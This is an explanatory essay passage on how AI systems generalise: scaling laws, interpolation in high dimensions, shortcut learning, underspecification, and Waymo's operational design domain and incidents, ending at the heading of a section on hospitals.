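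Text also does not record everything that produced it. Keller and Eisenmann describe a standard test of whether someone can keep track of another person's beliefs. In the test, a person finds a bag that contains popcorn but is labelled "chocolate", and wrongly expects chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, had passed the original test but failed to recognise that the person could now see the popcorn. Later researchers found that many such errors went away when the story spelled out what transparency implied. The models could reason about beliefs but had not connected "transparent" with seeing what is inside, perhaps because writers rarely state the connection.

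### What ten times the computation buys

Scaling laws put numbers on the returns to scale. These are formulas that researchers fit to the losses of many trained models, then use to forecast the loss of larger ones. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on new text, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β =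 0.28.

Hoffmann and colleagues' own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with ten times as much could multiply each by √10, or about 3.2. The two penalties then shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls by 4%, to about 1.86. The typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. The next tenfold increase reduces the loss by less. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024 and obtained different coefficients, which put the first reduction nearer 3%.

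A small reduction in loss averaged over all tokens can hide large improvements on a few. Most tokens are easy to predict, such as the end of a half-finished word, but a few depend on working something out. Suppose the larger model raises the probability of one token in a hundred from 0.1% to 90% and does no better on the rest. Its average loss falls by ln(900)/100, or 0.068, which is nearly all of the reduction above. Small improvements in loss are therefore compatible with new abilities, though the formula does not predict which ones.

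Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that a scaling law may summarise how models behave without giving a complete causal mechanism. Scaling laws also describe performance on held-out text, so a smooth curve is evidence only that larger models predict the training distribution better. Researchers have to measure separately whether larger models also cope better with a distribution shift.

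### Direct fit

Some defenders of scale concede that networks do not discover the rules behind their data, and deny that brains usually do either. Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein argued this in *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020). A flexible network that learns the curve y = x² from thousands of points between −3 and 3 will be accurate between those points without containing anything like the instruction "multiply x by itself", and it may be badly wrong at x = 10. Hasson and colleagues call this direct fit. If the samples are dense enough and cover nearly everything the system will meet, the region outside them hardly matters, and apparent extrapolation is really interpolation, or filling in between known cases. A child who recognises her aunt from a new angle, for example, can draw on the thousands of faces she has seen from every side.

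They suggest that brains, with their enormous numbers of adjustable connections and constant experience, may work in the same way. They compare this to evolution, which fits animals to their surroundings without any grasp of the principles involved. If they are right, failure far from the training data does not distinguish machines from people, because people would fail there too. There is some evidence for this, since people who grow up among one ethnic group are often worse at telling apart the faces of another.

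People also learn explicit rules, such as those of arithmetic, and apply them far outside their experience, so direct fit is a more convincing account of face recognition than of arithmetic. It also depends on dense sampling, which is impossible in a world with many independent features. Twenty features with ten possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations.

### Whether networks only interpolate

Critics sometimes say that neural networks merely interpolate between their training examples. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) tested this claim in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, using a strict definition of interpolation. A new example counts as interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the training examples, and as extrapolation otherwise. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of those examples, with no negative weights. If each patient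 in a dataset is a nail on a board, placed by age and blood pressure, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched tight around all the nails.

With a thousand patients and two measurements, nearly every new patient falls inside the hull, but with a hundred measurements almost none do. A new patient can be ordinary on every measurement and still be the most extreme so far on some combination, such as being light for her height, age and blood pressure together. One such combination is enough to put her outside the hull, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of measurements.

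Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones goes to zero if N is below

2^(d/2) / d

and to one if N is above it. For d = 20 this is about 51 points. For d = 100 it is about 11 trillion, and even a small image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 dimensions. These figures are rough, since the theorem describes a limit and real images do not fill a ball evenly, but experiments on real images showed the same trend. In one, the researchers took the 512 numbers with which a trained network represents each photograph and kept a few at random. With ten numbers, 90% of the test photographs lay inside the hull of the training set. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

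By this definition, networks that recognise new photographs are almost always extrapolating, so the charge of "mere interpolation" is false. Balestriero and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that whether an input lies inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to how well a network will perform on it.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that they had looked in the wrong space. He trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, then compressed the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the network's accuracy. In that smaller space, most test images lay inside the hull of the training images. He also found that networks were more accurate on test images close to training images, and that this pattern was stronger in the better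 networks.

The two results are compatible because whether a network interpolates depends on the coordinates used. Similarly, a village halfway along a winding road between two towns can be off the straight line that joins them on a map. Balestriero and colleagues had already shown that even data on a one-dimensional curve usually fall outside the hull if the curve bends through enough dimensions.

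Critics can therefore claim only that networks do well near their training examples and worse further away. The word "mere" is also hard to justify, because most of the achievement lies in learning how to arrange the images. A network that places two pictures of the same object close together, despite different lighting and backgrounds, has learned something about what makes the answer right. But all of these test images came from the same collections as the training images. Neither paper examined changes of conditions, which can put an input entirely outside the region those images occupy.

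### How much data people need

Brooks also objected that today's data sets can hold billions of examples of something a person could learn from a handful. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, roughly 10,000 times as many.

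In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) considered several possible reasons for the gap. Children may start with some innate knowledge, they connect words with what they see and touch, and they learn from people who respond to them. Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper on convex hulls, has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much raw data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. But much of that visual data is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth also learn to talk.

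A model that learns slowly can still end up with the right concept, so none of this shows that the finished model lacks understanding. The gap matters more in unfamiliar conditions, where examples are rare. A system that needs thousands of examples to form a concept will be least reliable there, while people can often manage with one or two.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

Many people have used *The Bitter Lesson* to justify ever larger language models, but Sutton has not. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether such models were an instance of the lesson. Sutton thought they were in part, since they use massive computation. But they also build in human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

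Earlier in the interview, Patel had put the argument from prediction to Sutton, that a model must build a world model to imitate trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton disagreed. He said that people have world models, but a system that mimics people learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. Once in use, the system also gets no signal about whether it said the right thing, and it does not change when events turn out differently from what it said. In July 2026, in remarks reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026), Sutton said a proper world model should be able to answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?"

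Sutton distinguished too sharply between predicting words and predicting events. A laboratory report describes what the experimenter did and then what happened, so a model that predicts the end of the report has predicted an outcome. But the model depends on the reports people chose to write, and during training it cannot run an experiment to settle an uncertainty.

Patel answered at more length in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, arguing that imitation can prepare a system to learn from experience. Developers had used reinforcement learning to produce models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which they could not have done without first training the models to imitate human writing. A network that writes random symbols will never produce a correct proof, so it will never earn a reward to learn from, but a model that already writes like a mathematician sometimes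 succeeds and can learn from that. Patel conceded that these models learn very inefficiently, depend on a limited supply of human data and do not keep learning once deployed.

Sutton accepts that combinations of this kind can work. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he credits AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, and the programming tool Claude Code with "true discovery", because something outside the language model tests what it produces. Proofs can be checked, and programs can be run to see whether they fail. Marcus makes a similar point about checking in mathematics. According to Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton now puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

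His most relevant objection here concerns gradient descent. He told Patel that it will find a solution to the problems in the training data, but if several solutions fit, nothing in the method favours one that generalises well. This is not quite right, because gradient descent does favour some solutions over others. Which ones it favours is, according to Zhao, one of the central questions in deep learning theory. But the solution it favours need not be the right one, as a tiny example shows.

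Suppose a model scores pictures of cows as w₁ × (cow shape) + w₂ × (grass), where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the right score for a cow is 1. In every training picture the cow stands on grass, so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Starting from zero, gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. The model then scores a cow on a beach at only 0.5. If the training data also includes one picture of a cow on a beach, only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 fit every picture, and gradient descent converges to those weights.

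More pictures of cows on grass, however many, would not have changed the weights. Sutton granted that a network will find the right solution when it is the only one that fits, though he would not call that generalisation. For a defender of scale, the purpose of varied data is to rule out the other solutions. It is much harder to know which pictures are missing in a large network, with billions of weights and features that nobody has listed.

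## The view that reliability within a stated domain matters, not understanding

A developer can state the conditions in which a system should work and measure how well it works in them, even though nobody can list everything missing from a large training set. This does not require deciding whether the system understands anything. The approach has some philosophical support, because many animals and machines do difficult things reliably without knowing why their methods work.

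### Competence without comprehension

*Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) takes its title from R. B. MacKenzie, who complained in 1868 that Darwin's theory allowed a perfect and beautiful machine to come about without anyone knowing how to make it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought this described natural selection accurately and was no objection to it. He credited Alan Turing with a similar insight about arithmetic. Before electronic computers, "computer" was a job, and many of the people who did it had mathematics degrees. Turing showed that they did not need to know what arithmetic was, because a device that reads symbols and follows fixed rules can do the same sums perfectly.

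One of Dennett's examples of competence without comprehension is the cuckoo chick, which pushes its host's eggs out of the nest and so gets more of the food. The chick benefits from this routine without understanding the reason for it. The routine works because cuckoos still hatch in the kind of nest in which it evolved, which an engineer would call its operating domain.

Dennett thought that machines could comprehend. He held that comprehension comes in degrees and consists of simpler abilities that involve no comprehension themselves. He argued that as a machine becomes more competent, the claim that it has no comprehension at all becomes less persuasive. This view is close to that of the defenders of scale, but in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he warned of "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

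Melanie Mitchell, one of the critics, and David Krakauer, also of the Santa Fe Institute, explored a related idea in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022). They suggest that there may be different modes of understanding, suited to different problems. People tend to build small causal models from little data, as Newton did when he explained the planets' motion by gravity. Large networks build enormous statistical models, and some, such as AlphaZero in chess and DeepMind's AlphaFold in protein structure, predict better than any person can. On their proposal, the statistical mode suits problems that call for vast recorded knowledge and where performance matters most, while the human mode suits problems with little recorded knowledge and strong causal mechanisms.

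Mitchell and Krakauer do not treat every high score as a new kind of understanding. They describe how BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then found that BERT could guess many of the answers from words such as "not", and when they removed these clues, it did no better than chance. Mitchell and Krakauer ask, without answering, whether relying on correlations would still be a "shortcut" if those correlations could do everything that human understanding does. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) offers a framework in which the assessor chooses the questions, the acceptable answers and the explanations, so a claim of understanding has a stated scope, much like a claim of reliability.

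Mitchell and Krakauer report that 51% of 480 researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Regulators have to decide about driverless cars without waiting for researchers to settle that disagreement.

### How engineers set the limits of a driverless taxi

Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a manufacturer must name its operational design domain when it applies for a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV grants the permit if it is satisfied that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk.

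The company also has to test the cars across the domain, including in rare conditions. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo begins with closed courses and then tests in phases on public roads. Total mileage is a poor guide to performance in rare conditions. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles but met only 30 closed freeway ramps, and handled all 30 correctly. If the cars failed at one closed ramp in ten, they would still handle 30 in a row correctly about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The 30 successes are therefore good evidence only against failure rates above roughly one in ten, and the other miles add almost no evidence about closed ramps.

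Once the cars are in service, the company has to monitor whether conditions are still within the domain. The car's software watches for hazards, while the company can restrict trips by weather and mark roads as closed on the cars' maps. Detecting a hazard helps only if the car then responds correctly. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes the interim remedy. On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the approved scope for all 3,791 affected vehicles, excluding more conditions that raised the risk of flooding on faster roads. A company can narrow a domain quickly because it doesn't have to retrain the cars' software. Waymo's first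 restrictions were not enough, and in May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports.

The cars also need a fallback for situations they cannot resolve. When a Waymo car cannot determine how to proceed, it requests advice from a remote team. The remote staff do not take control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Stopping to wait for advice may be safe on a quiet street but dangerous in front of a fire station.

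### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote team before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, while their requests created a backlog. The delays added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service.

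The city's supervisors held a hearing the following March. More than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, and on at least 63 occasions someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

A fallback that works for single cars can fail when they all need it at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each send remote staff one request an hour, and each request takes a minute to handle. Seventeen staff can keep up. If a power cut makes each car send a request every five minutes, the company receives 12,000 requests an hour and needs 200 staff. With only 50, it would be 9,000 requests behind after the first hour. These figures are invented because Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how many remote staff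 it had for each car.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. It has since given the cars information about regional outages. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the hearing that the company could now alert the whole fleet, so that cars need not contact remote staff at dark traffic lights (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). Waymo also said it had increased training for the staff who answer its emergency hotline.

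Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless car safety, called the episode a failure of operational management, not of software, according to Fortune (2025). The 7,000 crossings support his view because they show that the cars could usually apply the right rule at a dark signal. Critics can still point out that Waymo had to start telling its cars about power outages. A human driver who sees a whole street without lights infers that the power is out and that the next signal will probably be dark too.

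### Widening the domain and narrowing it again

A manufacturer that wants to cover a larger area in California must apply again and wait for the DMV's approval. In late 2022, Waymo's domain was San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. The DMV added parts of Los Angeles in January 2024, San José in March 2025, and further areas of Northern and Southern California in November 2025, when it also approved a new type of vehicle. San Diego's transit agency cited the power cut when it objected to the last of these expansions. The California Public Utilities Commission replied that the DMV was responsible for driving safety, but it asked Waymo how it protected passengers during disruptions.

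Waymo began freeway service in 2025. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, records that Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks six times in April 2026. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or done both.

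Waymo restricted freeway trips a second time, changed the software and began resuming service on June 25. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11 and will lift the ban only when the company shows it has corrected the faults. Waymo then stopped freeway service in other states too.

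The November failures were similar enough to those in May to cast doubt on the evidence for reopening the freeways. Either the tests after the repair did not include the kind of closure the cars later met, or there were too few of them to reveal a failure that had become rarer. The pattern was similar with school buses. Waymo changed its software in late 2025 because its cars were passing stopped buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations federal investigators are now examining happened after that update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

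Waymo says that the freeway construction incidents in November caused no collisions or injuries. Its taxis still run on California's ordinary streets, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that their crash rate per million miles is falling. The DMV could remove freeways from the taxis' operating domain and leave the rest open because it did not have to judge the software as a whole.

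### What a monitor cannot detect

A monitor can compare the inputs a system now receives with those it received during testing, but this comparison doesn't show whether the system's answers are still right. Suppose a city lets drivers continue with care at a flashing yellow light, and a self-driving taxi follows that rule perfectly. One month, the city sets many more lights to flash. In another month, the mix of lights is back to normal, but a new law requires drivers to stop at every flashing light. The monitor would detect the first change, even though the taxi still follows the law, but could miss the second, which makes the taxi's unchanged software wrong at every flashing light.

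| | Ordinary month | More flashing lights | New law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions with a steady light | 950 | 700 | 950 |
| Junctions with a flashing light | 50 | 300 | 50 |
| Times the taxi continues at a flashing light | 50 | 300 | 50 |
| Right response to a flashing light | continue | continue | stop |
| Errors | 0 | 0 | 50 |

An alarm based on the mix of lights would sound in the second month, when the taxi makes no errors, but not in the third, when it makes 50, because the third month's first three rows are the same as in an ordinary month.

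A more sophisticated monitor would not help. Without new labelled cases, it receives only the inputs X, the network's answers f(X) and perhaps the network's internal states, which also depend on X. The new law is a concept shift, which changes P(Y|X) but leaves P(X) the same. The distribution of everything the monitor receives therefore stays the same, and it raises the alarm exactly as often as before, even though the network's error rate has risen.

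Researchers have made more progress in separating harmful changes in inputs from harmless ones. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) study networks that make predictions from tables of data. Their method takes a batch of new, unlabelled cases and briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its earlier answers on those cases while staying correct on a small labelled set. These two aims conflict when the new cases are familiar, but the network can satisfy both more easily when they are unfamiliar, so the method raises an alarm if the loss on the labelled set is unusually low. Across 14 datasets, it matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts and was much less prone to false alarms on harmless ones.

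Nguyen and colleagues prove that the probability of a false alarm is at most

α + 1/(K + 1)

where α is a level chosen in advance and K is the number of calibration runs on familiar data. With α = 5% and K = 99, the limit is 6%. The proof applies whenever the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, which remains true when only the law changes. In the new-law month, then, the method would sound the alarm at most 6% of the time, although the taxi is wrong at every flashing light. Their separate proof that the method detects shifts covers only inputs very far from the familiar ones, and its condition failed on all ten benchmarks where they estimated it.

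Labelled cases can reveal the change. If inspectors check the taxi at randomly chosen junctions and it is now wrong at 5% of them, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If it is wrong at one junction in 10,000, they need about 30,000 checks for the same chance. Pure changes of this kind are probably uncommon on roads, because a new rule usually comes with a new sign. A police stop or a passenger's complaint can also serve as a label.

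### An open world

Critics object that nobody can list in advance every condition a system will meet in an open world, because the list contains only what its writers thought of. A system that meets a condition not on the list needs top-down reasoning, which Cummings says machine learning lacks. One of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Police officers and blocked views are both common, and the car's domain could easily have included that city, hour and weather.

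The same objection applies to the monitor. To notice that it has entered roadworks, a car has to recognise them, even when they are marked in an unfamiliar way. Waymo's freeway filing lists a failure to do this as a possible cause. So if a company relies on the software to detect the edge of its domain, it still matters whether the software has a sound concept of a construction zone.

Engineers can answer that they do not need a complete list. California's test allows some risk as long as it is not unreasonable, and human drivers also meet situations they handle badly. A cautious default can cover unlisted conditions, since software can slow down when a scene looks odd without identifying what is odd about it. Waymo's June update partly takes this approach, reducing speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. When caution is not enough, the company and the regulator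 can narrow the domain.

This answer works well for single cars and rare events, but during the power cut hundreds of cars were cautious at once and blocked the streets. Koopman would have companies declare more conditions in advance. After the power cut, he argued that regulators should require proof that driverless fleets could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). That would deal with disasters people can foresee. Cummings also wants clear criteria and certification before such technology reaches the public, so she and the engineers largely agree about what regulators should do. They disagree about how far a certificate can be trusted once conditions differ from those of the tests, and Waymo's repeated failures at closures after a repair favour her side.

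All three views predict success in familiar conditions and differ only about unfamiliar ones, so a falling crash rate on familiar streets cannot decide between the critics and the defenders of scale. Suppose a city starts marking its roadworks with blue ropes instead of orange cones, and no company has trained or tested its cars on blue ropes. Critics expect most human drivers to cope at once, but they expect a car whose makers have repaired its handling of cones to fail at the ropes nearly as often as it would have before the repair. Defenders of scale expect failures at the ropes to become rarer as training data grow larger and more varied, even if the data never include a blue rope. The engineers make no prediction about the ropes until someone tests the cars on them, and on their view a good record with cones does not justify letting the cars drive where there are ropes.

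## Why accuracy falls when conditions change

Researchers have tested many AI systems under conditions that differ from those in training, using photographs, X-rays, hospital records, satellite images and robots. Accuracy fell in most of these tests. Critics take such losses as a sign that the systems never grasped what their data meant. A simpler explanation is that the training data did not contain enough information to single out the right rule, so any learner could have picked a wrong one. Both explanations can be true of the same system. Better-chosen data should fix the failure if the training data were at fault, but not if the system cannot form the right concept.

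### Backgrounds and animals

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was in one of the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes could appear anywhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify them by location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) each separated the stars from the moons in the training pictures, and nothing in the pictures showed that shape was the intended rule. A convolutional network could not have used the location rule, because its design makes it insensitive to position.

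Suppose a network is trained to tell cows from camels in photographs. In the training pictures, the background (grass or sand) indicates the right animal 95% of the time. The animal's shape is the real basis for the answer, but the network misreads some shapes because animals stand at odd angles or behind fences, so a rule based on shape is right only 90% of the time. Training therefore favours the rule based on background.

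If the two clues' errors are independent, the network is most accurate when it uses the background and ignores shape. The background is right and the shape wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of pictures, while the shape is right and the background wrong in only 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%, so the background is more likely to be right whenever the clues disagree. If someone then photographs both animals in a concrete yard, the background rule scores 50%, while the shape rule still scores 90%.

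The network may have been able to recognise a cow's shape despite this failure. As with the earlier cow on a beach, the fix is to train on different pictures rather than more of the same kind. If a fraction q of the training pictures had uninformative backgrounds, the background rule would be right 0.95 − 0.45q of the time. Once q exceeds one ninth, that is below the 90% accuracy of judging by shape, so the network would use shape instead. It would also use shape on the original pictures if it could recognise shapes with 99% accuracy.

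Backgrounds mislead real networks too. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that misclassified cows on beaches and one that labelled an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep". Standard networks also classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. People use context too, and recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but their accuracy falls much less when the context is missing. This comparison supports the critics, at least for the image networks of the time.

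Animals also take shortcuts. Researchers once thought that rats navigated a maze by seeing subtle colour differences in its walls, but the rats were smelling the paint. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that nobody should credit a machine with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score equally well. This is a sensible default, but researchers still have to test whether the machine used the shortcut.

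### Equal scores, different rules

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structural" for failures like that of the cow and camel network, in which the training data favour the wrong rule. Networks trained in the same way should then fail in the same way. The paper focuses instead on underspecified training procedures, which can produce many networks that score equally well on held-out data but follow different rules. Accidents, such as the random starting values of the parameters, then determine which network the developer gets.

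The simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, with no neural network. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, and only this difference can be estimated from the early case counts. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2, so they fit the early counts equally well. But with the first pair, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, about 4.5%.

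The equations here are exactly right, so the forecaster's error cannot come from misunderstanding how epidemics work. The early counts lack the necessary information, so epidemiologists have to get it from other sources, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for labelling photographs, that differed only in the random numbers used in training. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million pictures, by varying the last stage of its training. They tested both sets on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, on artificially degraded versions of those photographs, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation among copies in brackets.

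| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies differed from one another more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, two copies gave different answers for 51% of the pictures, compared with 25% for ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. Ten otherwise identical networks for detecting diabetic eye disease also differed more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test.

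Underspecification explains these differences between copies, but not most of the fall in accuracy. The ResNet-50 average dropped by 56 points on pixelated pictures, far more than the 2.4-point spread between copies. Changing the random numbers produces only some of the rules a network could learn, so there may be better rules that no copy learned. Still, most of the loss must come from something the copies shared, in their design or their training pictures. BiT's results are evidence that scale helps, since it beat ResNet-50 by 10 points on ordinary pictures and by 26 on ObjectNet.

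### A ceiling on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error of a system that answers yes-or-no questions in a new setting. Let S be the source domain, where the system trained, and T the target domain, where people use it. For any rule the system could have learned,

ε(T) ≤ ε(S) + ½ d + λ

Here ε(S) and ε(T) are the rule's error rates in the two domains. Developers can estimate ε(S) with an ordinary held-out test.

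The divergence, d, measures how different the two domains are in terms of the rules the system could have learned. Any two of these rules disagree on some fraction of examples in S and some fraction in T. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two fractions across all pairs of rules. Estimating it requires examples from both domains but no labels.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single rule can achieve. If λ is large, no available rule works well in both domains, so we cannot expect training only on the source to produce a good rule for the target.

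If the network in the cows and camels example can follow only the background rule or the shape rule, λ is 0.20, because the shape rule is wrong on 10% of pictures in both settings. The two rules disagree on 14% of the training pictures and 50% of those from the yard, and the difference, 0.36, is half the divergence. The ceiling is then 0.05 + 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.61 for the background rule and 0.10 + 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.66 for the shape rule. Their actual errors in the yard are 0.50 and 0.10. Both are below their ceilings, but the shape rule has the higher ceiling even though it makes far fewer errors in the yard, because the two ceilings differ only in the training error.

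The earlier example of the driverless taxi and the flashing-light law illustrates λ. The new law did not change the inputs, so the divergence is zero, and the taxi made no errors before the law changed. But any fixed response to a flashing light is wrong under one law or the other, so λ is 5%, which equals the taxi's new error rate.

Engineers have tried to reduce the divergence by training networks to represent both domains in similar ways, but this can backfire. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a comparison in which the best joint rule made many more errors with such a network's features than with an ordinary network's. Training that removes information about which domain a picture came from may also remove information needed to label it.

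A critic who thinks that networks cannot form the right concepts in effect claims that λ is large. The cow and camel example supports only the weaker claim that a good rule was available but training produced a different one.

### Photographs

In practice, accuracy losses on photographs have been more regular than the theory requires. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures, following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. A broad range of existing networks lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new pictures. But each point gained on the old test came with more than a point on the new one. This is evidence against the suspicion that years of competition had fitted the networks to the old pictures, since in that case progress on the old test should have brought little progress on the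 new one.

Much of the loss in accuracy later turned out to be an artefact of how the pictures in the new test were chosen. Recht and colleagues had chosen pictures when enough human checkers agreed that they matched their labels. Because each picture had only a few checkers, some ambiguous ones passed by chance, which made the new test harder than intended. Logan Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) and found that only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

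In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues compared networks' accuracy on familiar data and under changed conditions, using everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. They rescaled both accuracies with the normal distribution, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and plotted one against the other. The networks fell close to a straight line, whatever their design, training set size or training time. If a change in conditions lowers every rescaled score by half a unit, for example, better networks lose less accuracy. A network with 90% accuracy falls to 78%, while one with 99% falls to 97%.

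This result favours scale, since anything that raises ordinary accuracy also tends to raise accuracy elsewhere. But a network that stays on the line has no special ability to cope with change, and it still loses some accuracy when conditions change. The relationship was also weaker in some cases, including some artificial image corruptions and tissue slides from different hospitals. The line cannot be used to choose among D'Amour's 50 copies, because their ordinary scores were almost the same.

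Some later networks have risen well above the line. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures and captions on the web. CLIP and an older network, ResNet-101, both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72% and ResNet-101 scored 33%. Alex Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, traced the advantage of such networks mainly to the diversity of their training pictures. This supports the defenders' prediction that varied data help. It is less clear that CLIP copes better with novelty, because ObjectNet's pictures may have been less novel to a network trained on web pictures.

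### Hospitals

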